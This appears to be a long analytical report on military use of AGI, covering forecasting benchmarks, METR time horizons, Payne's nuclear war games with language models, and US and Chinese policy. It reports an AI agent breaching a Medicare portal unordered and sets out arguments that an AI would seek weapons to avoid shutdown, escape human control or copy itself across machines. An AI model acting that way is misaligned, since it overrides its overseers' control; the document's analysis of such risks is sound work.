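Forecasting is closer to a commander's work. The website Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI programs, or bots, the same questions about future events. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) treats as a statistical tie. The comparison was between a team of ten professionals and one of the ten best bots. Single models were weaker, and *The AI Superforecasters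 Are Here* describes AI in May as still far behind the professionals.

A tie with the best human forecasters is impressive but not superhuman. The contest was also easier in some ways than forecasting in war. Metaculus supplies clearly worded questions with a fixed date and a rule for deciding the answer, while an intelligence officer must first work out which question to ask, and the enemy may be planting false evidence.

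### Long tasks and cyberattack

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes the people, at which the model succeeds half the time.

At the start of 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by December, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40. In March her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every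 3.6 months. If that rate held, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

There are good reasons not to take the exact numbers literally:

- **Few long tasks:** for the 12-hour model, METR's range of plausible values ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, also warn that measurement is becoming more difficult.
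- **Uncertain human times:** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.
- **Unequal steps:** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on the early part of the trend more than on the recent part.
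- **A low pass mark:** few commanders would accept a planner that fails half the time. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the best horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The doubling time is the most reliable of these findings, and it supports the view that general-purpose models will soon handle long projects, at least in software.

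Skill at software carries over to cyberattack. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) explains that critical is the most dangerous rating in the company's safety framework. Bilge writes for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the admission came from OpenAI. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, but an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June without anyone ordering it to, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Of the abilities an army might want from an AGI, cyberattack may be the one that current models are closest to mastering.

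### Judgement and physical skill

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. The models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review*.

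The likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, the method that taught the X-62A's programs to fly, works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and reward the right ones. It works badly where success is hard to define or takes months to become clear, such as in choosing a new research direction. Much of a general's work is like this. For example, an officer who recommends delaying an offensive may never learn whether attacking at once would have gone better.

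Two tasks from AI research are weak evidence about judgement in general, and models may improve at them as quickly as they improved at mathematics. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but grants that present models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls the idea that GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work "totally wrong". The lack of learning capabilities fits the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing long-term memories.

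Robots lag furthest behind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Robots that cannot yet do this are a long way from being able to clear a building or repair a tank under fire.

How much this matters depends on the system's job. Planning a campaign needs no robot body, because it consists of reading, calculating and writing. Designing a weapon doesn't need one either, since human technicians can build and test the prototype on the machine's instructions. Fighting does need a body, though not a human-shaped one, and an AGI could fight through existing drones, missiles and uncrewed aircraft. It could not take over the work soldiers do with their hands and feet, such as loading, repairing,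 searching houses and holding ground. An army could therefore have an excellent machine planner years before it could do without infantry.

### Payne's nuclear war games

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested whether general-purpose models can think strategically. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Over 21 games, each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself.

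The two powers resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 options that rises from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted it from a 44-rung ladder that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Payne gave the models only a verbal description of each option, without the score used to rank it.

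At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table gives each model's results as percentages of the 14 times it played a side, counting a game against itself twice.

| Model | Games won against rivals | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
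|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

No model chose any of the eight options for yielding, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

The results depended heavily on whether the scenario set a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against rivals. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two out of six with one. A test of a model's restraint in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

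The figures for all-out war need correcting because the game included accidents, which Payne added to imitate the confusion of real crises. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. Accidents never made an action milder, and at least one happened in 86 per cent of the games.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. In the third game, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne reports all this, but also writes in one passage that GPT "proved willing" to go to the top of the ladder, which its choices do not support. Just before GPT-5.2's final warning became a war, Gemini had predicted only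 a nuclear threat. Payne treats this as a disastrous misjudgement, but the prediction was nearly right about what GPT-5.2 had chosen.

The rules also rewarded aggression. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A concession would usually have lost territory and gained nothing, so the scoring partly explains the lack of concessions. The descriptions of the two leaders may also have contributed, since one was described as cunning and dramatic, with a high tolerance for risk. However, the three models played very differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot fully explain their behaviour.

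Even with these faults, the games are good evidence of some strategic skill. When the stakes were low, Claude built trust by doing what it announced 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels of escalation, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and its rivals never adjusted, although they could see its record. The models bluffed, tracked reputations and predicted each other's moves, often accurately, even though nobody had trained them to run a nuclear crisis.

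The models also made mistakes that a good staff officer might have caught. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2, which was about to lose anyway, threatened a strategic attack and won.

The study cannot show how the models compare with people, because no people played. A model could play badly and still win if its opponent, also a model, played worse. Payne does cite a 2024 experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues gave a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed easily with the scenario's wording.

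The games also cannot show what a model would do with real weapons. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton, suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do, according to Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026). The models may also have recognised that they were playing a game. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones tested, as they since have.

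### Does command need another kind of reasoning?

The war scholars Hunter and Bowen argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that command depends on abduction, while machine learning depends on induction. They conclude that because one kind of logic cannot replace the other, no amount of extra data or computing power will make AI a good commander.

Induction means drawing a general rule from many cases. Abduction means looking for the best explanation of a particular fact, even without similar cases. Suppose an enemy battalion stops using its radios. An inductive program might predict an attack with 80 per cent confidence because radio silence came before an attack in 40 of 50 earlier cases. A commander might also notice that villagers are moving back into houses near the battalion's position, and guess that the battalion has gone.

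If the objection is right, a machine could have an enormous store of past cases and still fail whenever the enemy did something new. Wars contain many such moments, because each side tries to surprise the other.

The argument is weakest where it infers what a system can do from how it learns. Mathematical proof relies on deduction, which also differs from induction. If training on examples confined a model to induction, Claude could not have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hunter and Bowen also equate machine learning with narrow AI, a view that general-purpose models have made much less plausible since 2023.

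Models can produce abductive explanations. In Payne's games, one model gave deception and poor impulse control as possible reasons why a rival's actions did not match its announcements, then chose to assume deception. But these explanations can be wrong. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to poor self-control, when it seems to have been a deliberate strategy. The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's manifest also combined scattered facts into a false explanation.

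There seems to be no barrier in principle to building such a system, but reliability remains a serious problem. A mathematician can run a model's proof through a checker and have the model try again if the proof is faulty, but a commander may not be able to check a guess about the enemy until the battle is over. Engineers who want to train a model on the result may have to wait just as long.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

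Avi Goldfarb, of the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, of Georgia Tech, approach the problem through economics. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) opens with a passage from Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that a commander's talent operates outside any set of rules. Their fuller argument, as Georgia Tech summarises it, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data describe the situation, prediction interprets them, and judgement decides which action best fits the decision-maker's goals and values.

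According to Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, good data and clear judgement become more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier, because decisions need all three. Both may be missing in war. An online shop can learn from millions of similar purchases and has the clear aim of selling more, whereas an army has few wars to learn from, faces an enemy who hides and lies, and serves politicians who may disagree about its aims.

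They expect enemies to attack each other's data and judgement, for example by feeding false images to a targeting system. They also expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, because someone has to manage the data and decisions. They therefore expect uncertainty and friction instead of "rapid robotic wars", a phrase from their abstract, which is reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022).

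Later evidence supports much of this. The tie on Metaculus shows how good and cheap prediction has become, and METR's results suggest that judgement is still scarce. If Maven recommended the school in Minab because of old map data, the fault lay in the data. The pace of the strikes on Iran fits the forecast about speed less well, though commanders still had to judge for themselves whether more strikes would bring success.

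The argument is weaker as a forecast about AGI. Goldfarb and Lindsay treat AI as a machine for prediction, but a system that could do most cognitive tasks would by definition also do much of the judging. It could compare the likely results of ten plans and identify which one best served a stated aim. It could not settle disagreements about what the aim should be, though a human government would struggle with that too.

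Poor data would limit even a superintelligence. A very capable system could infer more from the same reports than a human staff could, and it could suggest where to send the next drone. But if there is no sensor data from inside a bunker, and several explanations fit the evidence equally well, even a more intelligent system could not determine which one is true.

### How soon?

Forecasts differ by decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. In November, Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Erdil. Patel also interviewed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Christiano's view.

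| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the panel | AGI as the panel defined it | 80% before 2100; if it comes, most likely by 2050 |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | The same | 80% before 2100; if it comes, most likely by 2047 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
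| Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, unless developers slow down |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Given an 80 per cent chance of that, the probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), so the median without this assumption would be later than 2050.

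The panel's definition may, however, be too strict for a military system. It requires an AGI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AGI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An army might still want a system that failed all three requirements, such as a secret one that could not do civilian jobs and cost a hundred times as much as a general staff but planned campaigns brilliantly.

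The survey also came before the autumn's results in mathematics. Its median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Cotra's January forecast was also too low. Two recent errors in the same direction are a reason to make the forecast dates earlier, but only somewhat, because both errors concern software tasks, which are among the things models do best.

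Patel expects much faster progress because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at. A laboratory can measure whether a new training recipe works better than the old one, so a model can try thousands of recipes. There are signs that this has begun. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to its own use of AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

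Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how far AI will speed up its own development. Better AI could find better ways to train AI, and the resulting systems could find still better ones, using the same chips and roughly the same data. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that weaknesses such as slow learning would then disappear quickly. Erdil doubts that this process would continue for long and expects human work to be fully automated around 2040.

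METR's finding about judgement supports Erdil. Designing useful tests is part of AI research, and the models could not do it. If people still have to choose the directions and write the tests, those steps will limit the speed of the whole process, just as the commanders' ten hours limited planning under Amdahl's law. If the models learn to do that work too, Patel and Kokotajlo may well be right.

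Even Erdil's lower estimate is a one-in-five chance that machines will be more competent than any human expert in little more than two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their estimates are not far apart, and that either is high enough for governments to need a plan.

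## Whether armed forces would turn it into a weapon

The United States has already used a general-purpose model to help plan its strikes on Iran, although the model's developer had built it mainly for civilian customers. Armed forces would probably want an AGI at least as much as they want current models. It is less clear whether they would also let it command troops or fire missiles, and whether anyone could stop them.

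People who expect AGI to be weaponised give three main reasons: states fear that a rival will weaponise it first, a general system can easily switch from civilian to military work, and an AI that improved itself might seek military power without being asked.

### Fear of a rival

The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that the German project was far from producing a weapon, but the American project continued. So a state may start a weapons programme because of a threat that turns out not to exist, and may keep going after it finds out.

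This reason applies to any useful military technology, including radar and cheap drones. AGI would add to the fear if people believed its first owner would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. Unlike a country that is late with radar, one that is late with AGI might never get the chance to catch up. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) expects the race between the United States and China to intensify as AGI comes closer.

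*Against Racing to AGI*, co-written by the philosopher Leonard Dung, disputes the view that racing serves powerful countries' interests. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

A simple game shows how much the decision to race depends on the risks. Suppose two states can each race or hold back. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10, but if the winning system escapes control, which has probability *q*, both states lose 100 instead. When both race, each has an equal chance of winning, and when both hold back, nothing changes. A state that races alone can expect 10(1 − q) − 100q. The table gives one state's expected result.

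| Choices | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −14.5 | −28 |

With a 5 per cent risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and end up worse off than if both had held back. With a 20 per cent risk, a state should hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because racing yields −20 and holding back yields −28. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back when *q* reaches one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Above that level, an agreement that both sides can verify might work, since neither would gain by breaking it.

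The values are invented, and the game leaves out the extra risk that comes from rushing. If the risk rose from 20 to 30 per cent when both states raced, the payoff from a race would be −30, and holding back would be slightly better even against a rival that raced. Leaders who think they can control an AGI, or who cannot tell what the other side is doing, will find the case for racing more convincing than leaders who doubt they can control one and can see what the other side is doing.

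### From civilian to military work

A country with nuclear power stations would still need time to build a bomb. It would have to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, design a warhead and test its parts, which might alert foreign inspectors. Much of the work of turning a general AI system into a weapon would already be done when an army acquired it. A system that can organise deliveries for a supermarket chain can probably learn to organise ammunition supplies for a division. The army would still have to give the system secure computers, classified data, connections to military equipment and permission to use them.

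The Pentagon is already bringing existing AI models into military units. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that does this to streamline the work of units including the 82nd Airborne Division. Most paperwork is far from combat, but the same model that can summarise maintenance reports can also summarise files on possible targets.

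An AI system's generality makes it easy to turn into a weapon, whether or not the system matches human ability. The argument therefore applies to present general-purpose models and would apply more strongly to an AGI. It applies much less to narrow AI, such as a chess program, which has little military use.

The argument is also stronger for planning and invention than for controlling weapons. Engineers would still have to connect the system to missiles or drones and test whether it reacted fast enough under jamming. Planning needs no such equipment, so an outside inspector might not be able to tell whether a computer centre was scheduling trains or planning an invasion.

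### An AI that arms itself

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the system itself might start its own weaponisation. They build on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's proposal that AI systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose.

Suppose an AI's only goal is to cure cancer. It cannot do so if somebody switches it off or a rival AI takes its computers. It therefore has a reason to acquire physical weapons, or software for attacking other systems, so that it can defeat anyone who might do either, or at least make them bargain. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a "militarization drive" and conclude that even a benevolent AI might become a dangerous military one.

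In their account, the strength of the drive depends on how many potential rivals the AI has and how quickly it improves compared with those rivals. They warn that the drive could lead to nuclear strikes on rival AIs, war between two AIs or blackmail by threatening a global catastrophe.

Unlike the other two reasons, this one requires something close to an AGI. The system would have to pursue a lasting goal, understand who could obstruct it and be able to obtain weapons. A model that stops after answering one request would have no goal to defend. The argument also assumes that seeking weapons is worth the risk. If people could still switch the AI off, collecting weapons would give them a reason to do so, and the AI might protect its goal better by being useful.

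Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether a capable system would try to improve itself. The improved version might have different goals, so the original would face the same danger from its successor that people face from AI. This would give the AI a good reason for caution unless it found a reliable way to pass on its goals. A system might also seek weapons without improving itself, or people might improve it.

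If Turchin and Denkenberger are right, armed forces could decide against weaponising an AGI and still face an armed one. But their argument gives armed forces no reason to want one, because its weapons would serve its own goals. The argument is better evidence that an AGI would be hard to control than that armed forces would choose to use one.

### The American steering committee

The US defence act for 2026 mentions AGI. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the Pentagon to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it together. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's AI chief, and the secretary of defence can add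 more.

The law gives the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".
2. Analyse forecasts for technologies that could lead to AGI, such as new models, AI agents and brain-inspired chips.
3. Assess what adversaries may do with AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
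4. Study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks could affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adoption and oversight, including resources, measurable goals and ways for people to override the AI.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and prepare defences against it.

The fifth duty also covers safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". The law deals mainly with how the Pentagon should adopt these systems, not whether it should. Still, the committee's job is to write policy, and Section 1535 does not order anyone to build a weapon.

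The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, even though the U.S. Senate bill behind the idea, *119 S2604 IS* (2025), would have put "Artificial General Intelligence" in the committee's name. Lawfare notes this gap and says people commonly understand AGI as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. A member who used that definition might think the committee had years to prepare, while one who used a looser definition might think AGI had already arrived.

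The committee must meet at least once every three months. In March, Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) described the committee as "nascent" and reported that Senator Jim Banks wanted it to study China's most influential AI figures, the country's security practices and the possible sabotage of advanced models. By early December there was no public report of a meeting, but the committee may have met privately, since the law does not require it to announce its meetings.

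The committee's findings should provide better evidence. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, though a classified annex may contain the details that matter most. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that works with six leading AI developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It first met on 15 October and set up protocols, a risk study and several committees, according to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026).

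The Department of War's January strategy, which concerns present AI, is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). A department with that aim is unlikely to ignore a much more capable system, although the strategy does not commit it to giving an AGI control of weapons.

### China's interest and China's warning

The Chinese government also wants military AI. It said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and the *PLA Daily* essay by Rong and Hu shows that some Chinese officers have thought about AGI in particular. This does not prove that China has a programme to weaponise AGI.

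In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival.

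The essay also warns that armed forces are deploying autonomous combat systems faster, that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. It adds that international law does not settle who is guilty when such a system commits a war crime. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for countries to stop treating it as a weapon in their rivalry.

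This does not commit China to restraint. A government can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still arm itself with AI because it fears its rival more. The essay proposes starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build enough trust for progress elsewhere. It also blames "certain countries", apparently the United States, for export controls and for damaging the trust that agreements on military AI would need.

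The warning still matters because supporters of racing often assume that China would never hold back. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that worry American researchers. If both governments think the risk is high, their situation is closer to the right-hand column of the table above, where mutual restraint can be stable.

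### Predictability, cost and domestic power

Commanders also have reason to hesitate, because an officer who plans an attack needs to know where each unit will be and what it will do. A highly capable system that does something unexpected may ruin the plan or hit friendly troops. The Phalanx accidents show that even a simple weapon can surprise the people who use it, and a system that chooses its own methods could do so in many more ways.

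Human subordinates are unpredictable too. Many armies practise mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and leave subordinates to choose how to achieve it. These armies accept some surprises because a captain on the spot may see an opportunity that headquarters cannot. An army could similarly come to trust an AGI after years of exercises. It would probably trust one with planning, where officers can reject a strange proposal, sooner than with firing missiles.

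Armies may also find that cheaper systems are good enough. The Pentagon wants masses of expendable drones for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, and a drone that only has to find and hit a truck does not need general intelligence. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* describes a 2025 paper by Dubber and Lazar on "Military AI Cyber Agents", which would plan and carry out cyberattacks from beginning to end. Dubber and Lazar consider these agents the most urgent military AI threat and argue that they do not require superintelligence. Such an agent could copy itself, run on many computers at once and store its data in several places, so destroying one machine would not stop it.

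Cheap systems reduce the need for an AGI to control weapons, but they do not replace it as a planner or inventor. Once an AGI existed, giving it another military task might also cost an army less than building a new narrow program. The army would have to pay to develop the new program, whereas civilian customers would already have paid for much of the AGI's development.

Political leaders have another reason for caution, because whoever controlled an AGI that could subdue foreign rivals might also be able to subdue domestic ones. A president might not want the generals to have such a system, or a legislature might not want the president to have it. This distrust could keep the armed forces from getting the system, but it could equally lead a government to take control of it in secret.

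### Anthropic's refusal

Developers may also refuse to let armed forces use their systems as weapons. The most important test so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It showed what can happen when a government wants a general-purpose model without the developer's restrictions, although it did not involve an AGI.

Anthropic was willing to work with the armed forces and had loosened its terms for national security customers. It still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's account. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and two days later the company refused. Amodei argued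 that present models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, so his objection to them might not apply to a more reliable system.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems created a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) values the company's lost contract at $200 million.

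Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled differently on parallel measures. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation". *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but could not label Anthropic a security risk as punishment or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

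On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a separate 2018 law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign of a decision.

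Both sides have a serious argument. An army cannot safely depend on a supplier that might object to a lawful operation in the middle of a war. But requiring only that an operation be lawful is a weak limit when the law barely covers the technology, and the developer may understand better than the army how its model fails.

Anthropic's competitors accepted broader terms. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Under its contract, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop, so this clause adds little to the existing rules. In April, Google reportedly agreed to any lawful government use of its models in classified work. Its contract reportedly advises against autonomous weapons without appropriate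 human oversight but gives the company no veto over lawful operations.

A single company's refusal therefore did little to keep general-purpose models out of war, and it did not even keep Claude out of the campaign against Iran. The only company with an AGI would be in a stronger position, because the Pentagon could not turn to a competitor, but the government would also have much more reason to force it to cooperate.

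### RAND's exercises and the Rideout strategy

RAND has studied how officials might respond to such choices. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play the principals committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. They receive a scenario that combines an immediate crisis with a sign of where AI is heading. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group has two hours to work out what is happening and recommend a response.

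By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, with about 13 people per session and more than 1,400 player hours overall. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency".

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another scenario, "Two Moonshots", in which participants' advice depended on how they defined AGI. For example, someone who imagines an excellent office assistant will see a rival's AGI as an economic problem, while someone who imagines a machine that can disable nuclear weapons may recommend sabotage. The Pentagon's steering committee could have the same difficulty, because the law governing it leaves the definition open.

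Such exercises cannot predict what a real government would do, because the participants don't risk soldiers' lives or answer to voters, and real crises last longer than two hours. But real officials, like the participants, would have to act before they agreed on what the other side had built.

In another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI weapons. They advise against concentrating on winning the race to AGI or trying to slow it down. Their strategy does not depend on who builds AGI first. It aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave future leaders with as many options as possible.

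Rideout would weaken the fear that drives the race, because a country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to rush its own. But it would not keep AI out of war, because the best defence against an enemy's AI might be another AI, and an army that built one for defence could later use it to attack. The strategy also works only if defences can keep up with the attacker. If a rival's AGI gave it a decisive advantage, no amount of preparation would be enough.

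## Whether greater intelligence would win wars

An armed force using an AGI would still have to defeat its enemy. People who expect it to do so easily usually mean that it would have a decisive advantage over every rival, including nuclear-armed states. Gaining such an advantage is much harder than winning a battle, or even a war against one country.

### The case for a decisive advantage

Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1 per cent of human ones. Such a model might find so many weaknesses in an enemy's computers that its owner could launch a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the enemy unable to strike back in kind. The phrase adapts the nuclear strategists' term for a first strike that destroys so many missiles that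 the enemy cannot retaliate. This cyber strike is Mitre's main example of a wonder weapon.

Hendrycks and colleagues make the broader claim that superintelligence would be "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", so the machine that invents weapons would matter more than any weapon it invented. An enemy might learn to counter one new drone, but by then the machine could have designed several others. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some kinds of superweapon that nobody can foresee today.

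A short lead could become a long one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might speed up AI research tenfold, fitting a decade of progress into a year. If weapons research sped up as much, a country that reached superintelligence one year before its rival would do ten years of research in that year while the rival did one, putting it nine years ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters believe that the leader's AI would also keep improving itself, so the gap would widen until nobody could close it.

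Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors who overthrew the Aztecs. The comparison shows how large they think the gap could be, but it overstates the role of technology in the conquest. The few hundred Spaniards who landed in 1519 had steel, guns and horses, but they also had many thousands of local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war.

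Mitre is more cautious than the dominance doctrine. He says only that AGI "might" produce a wonder weapon. He adds that in past military revolutions, adopting a new technology well mattered more than making the breakthrough first. A country could therefore build the first AGI and still lose its lead to a rival whose army reorganised faster.

### Opponents adapt

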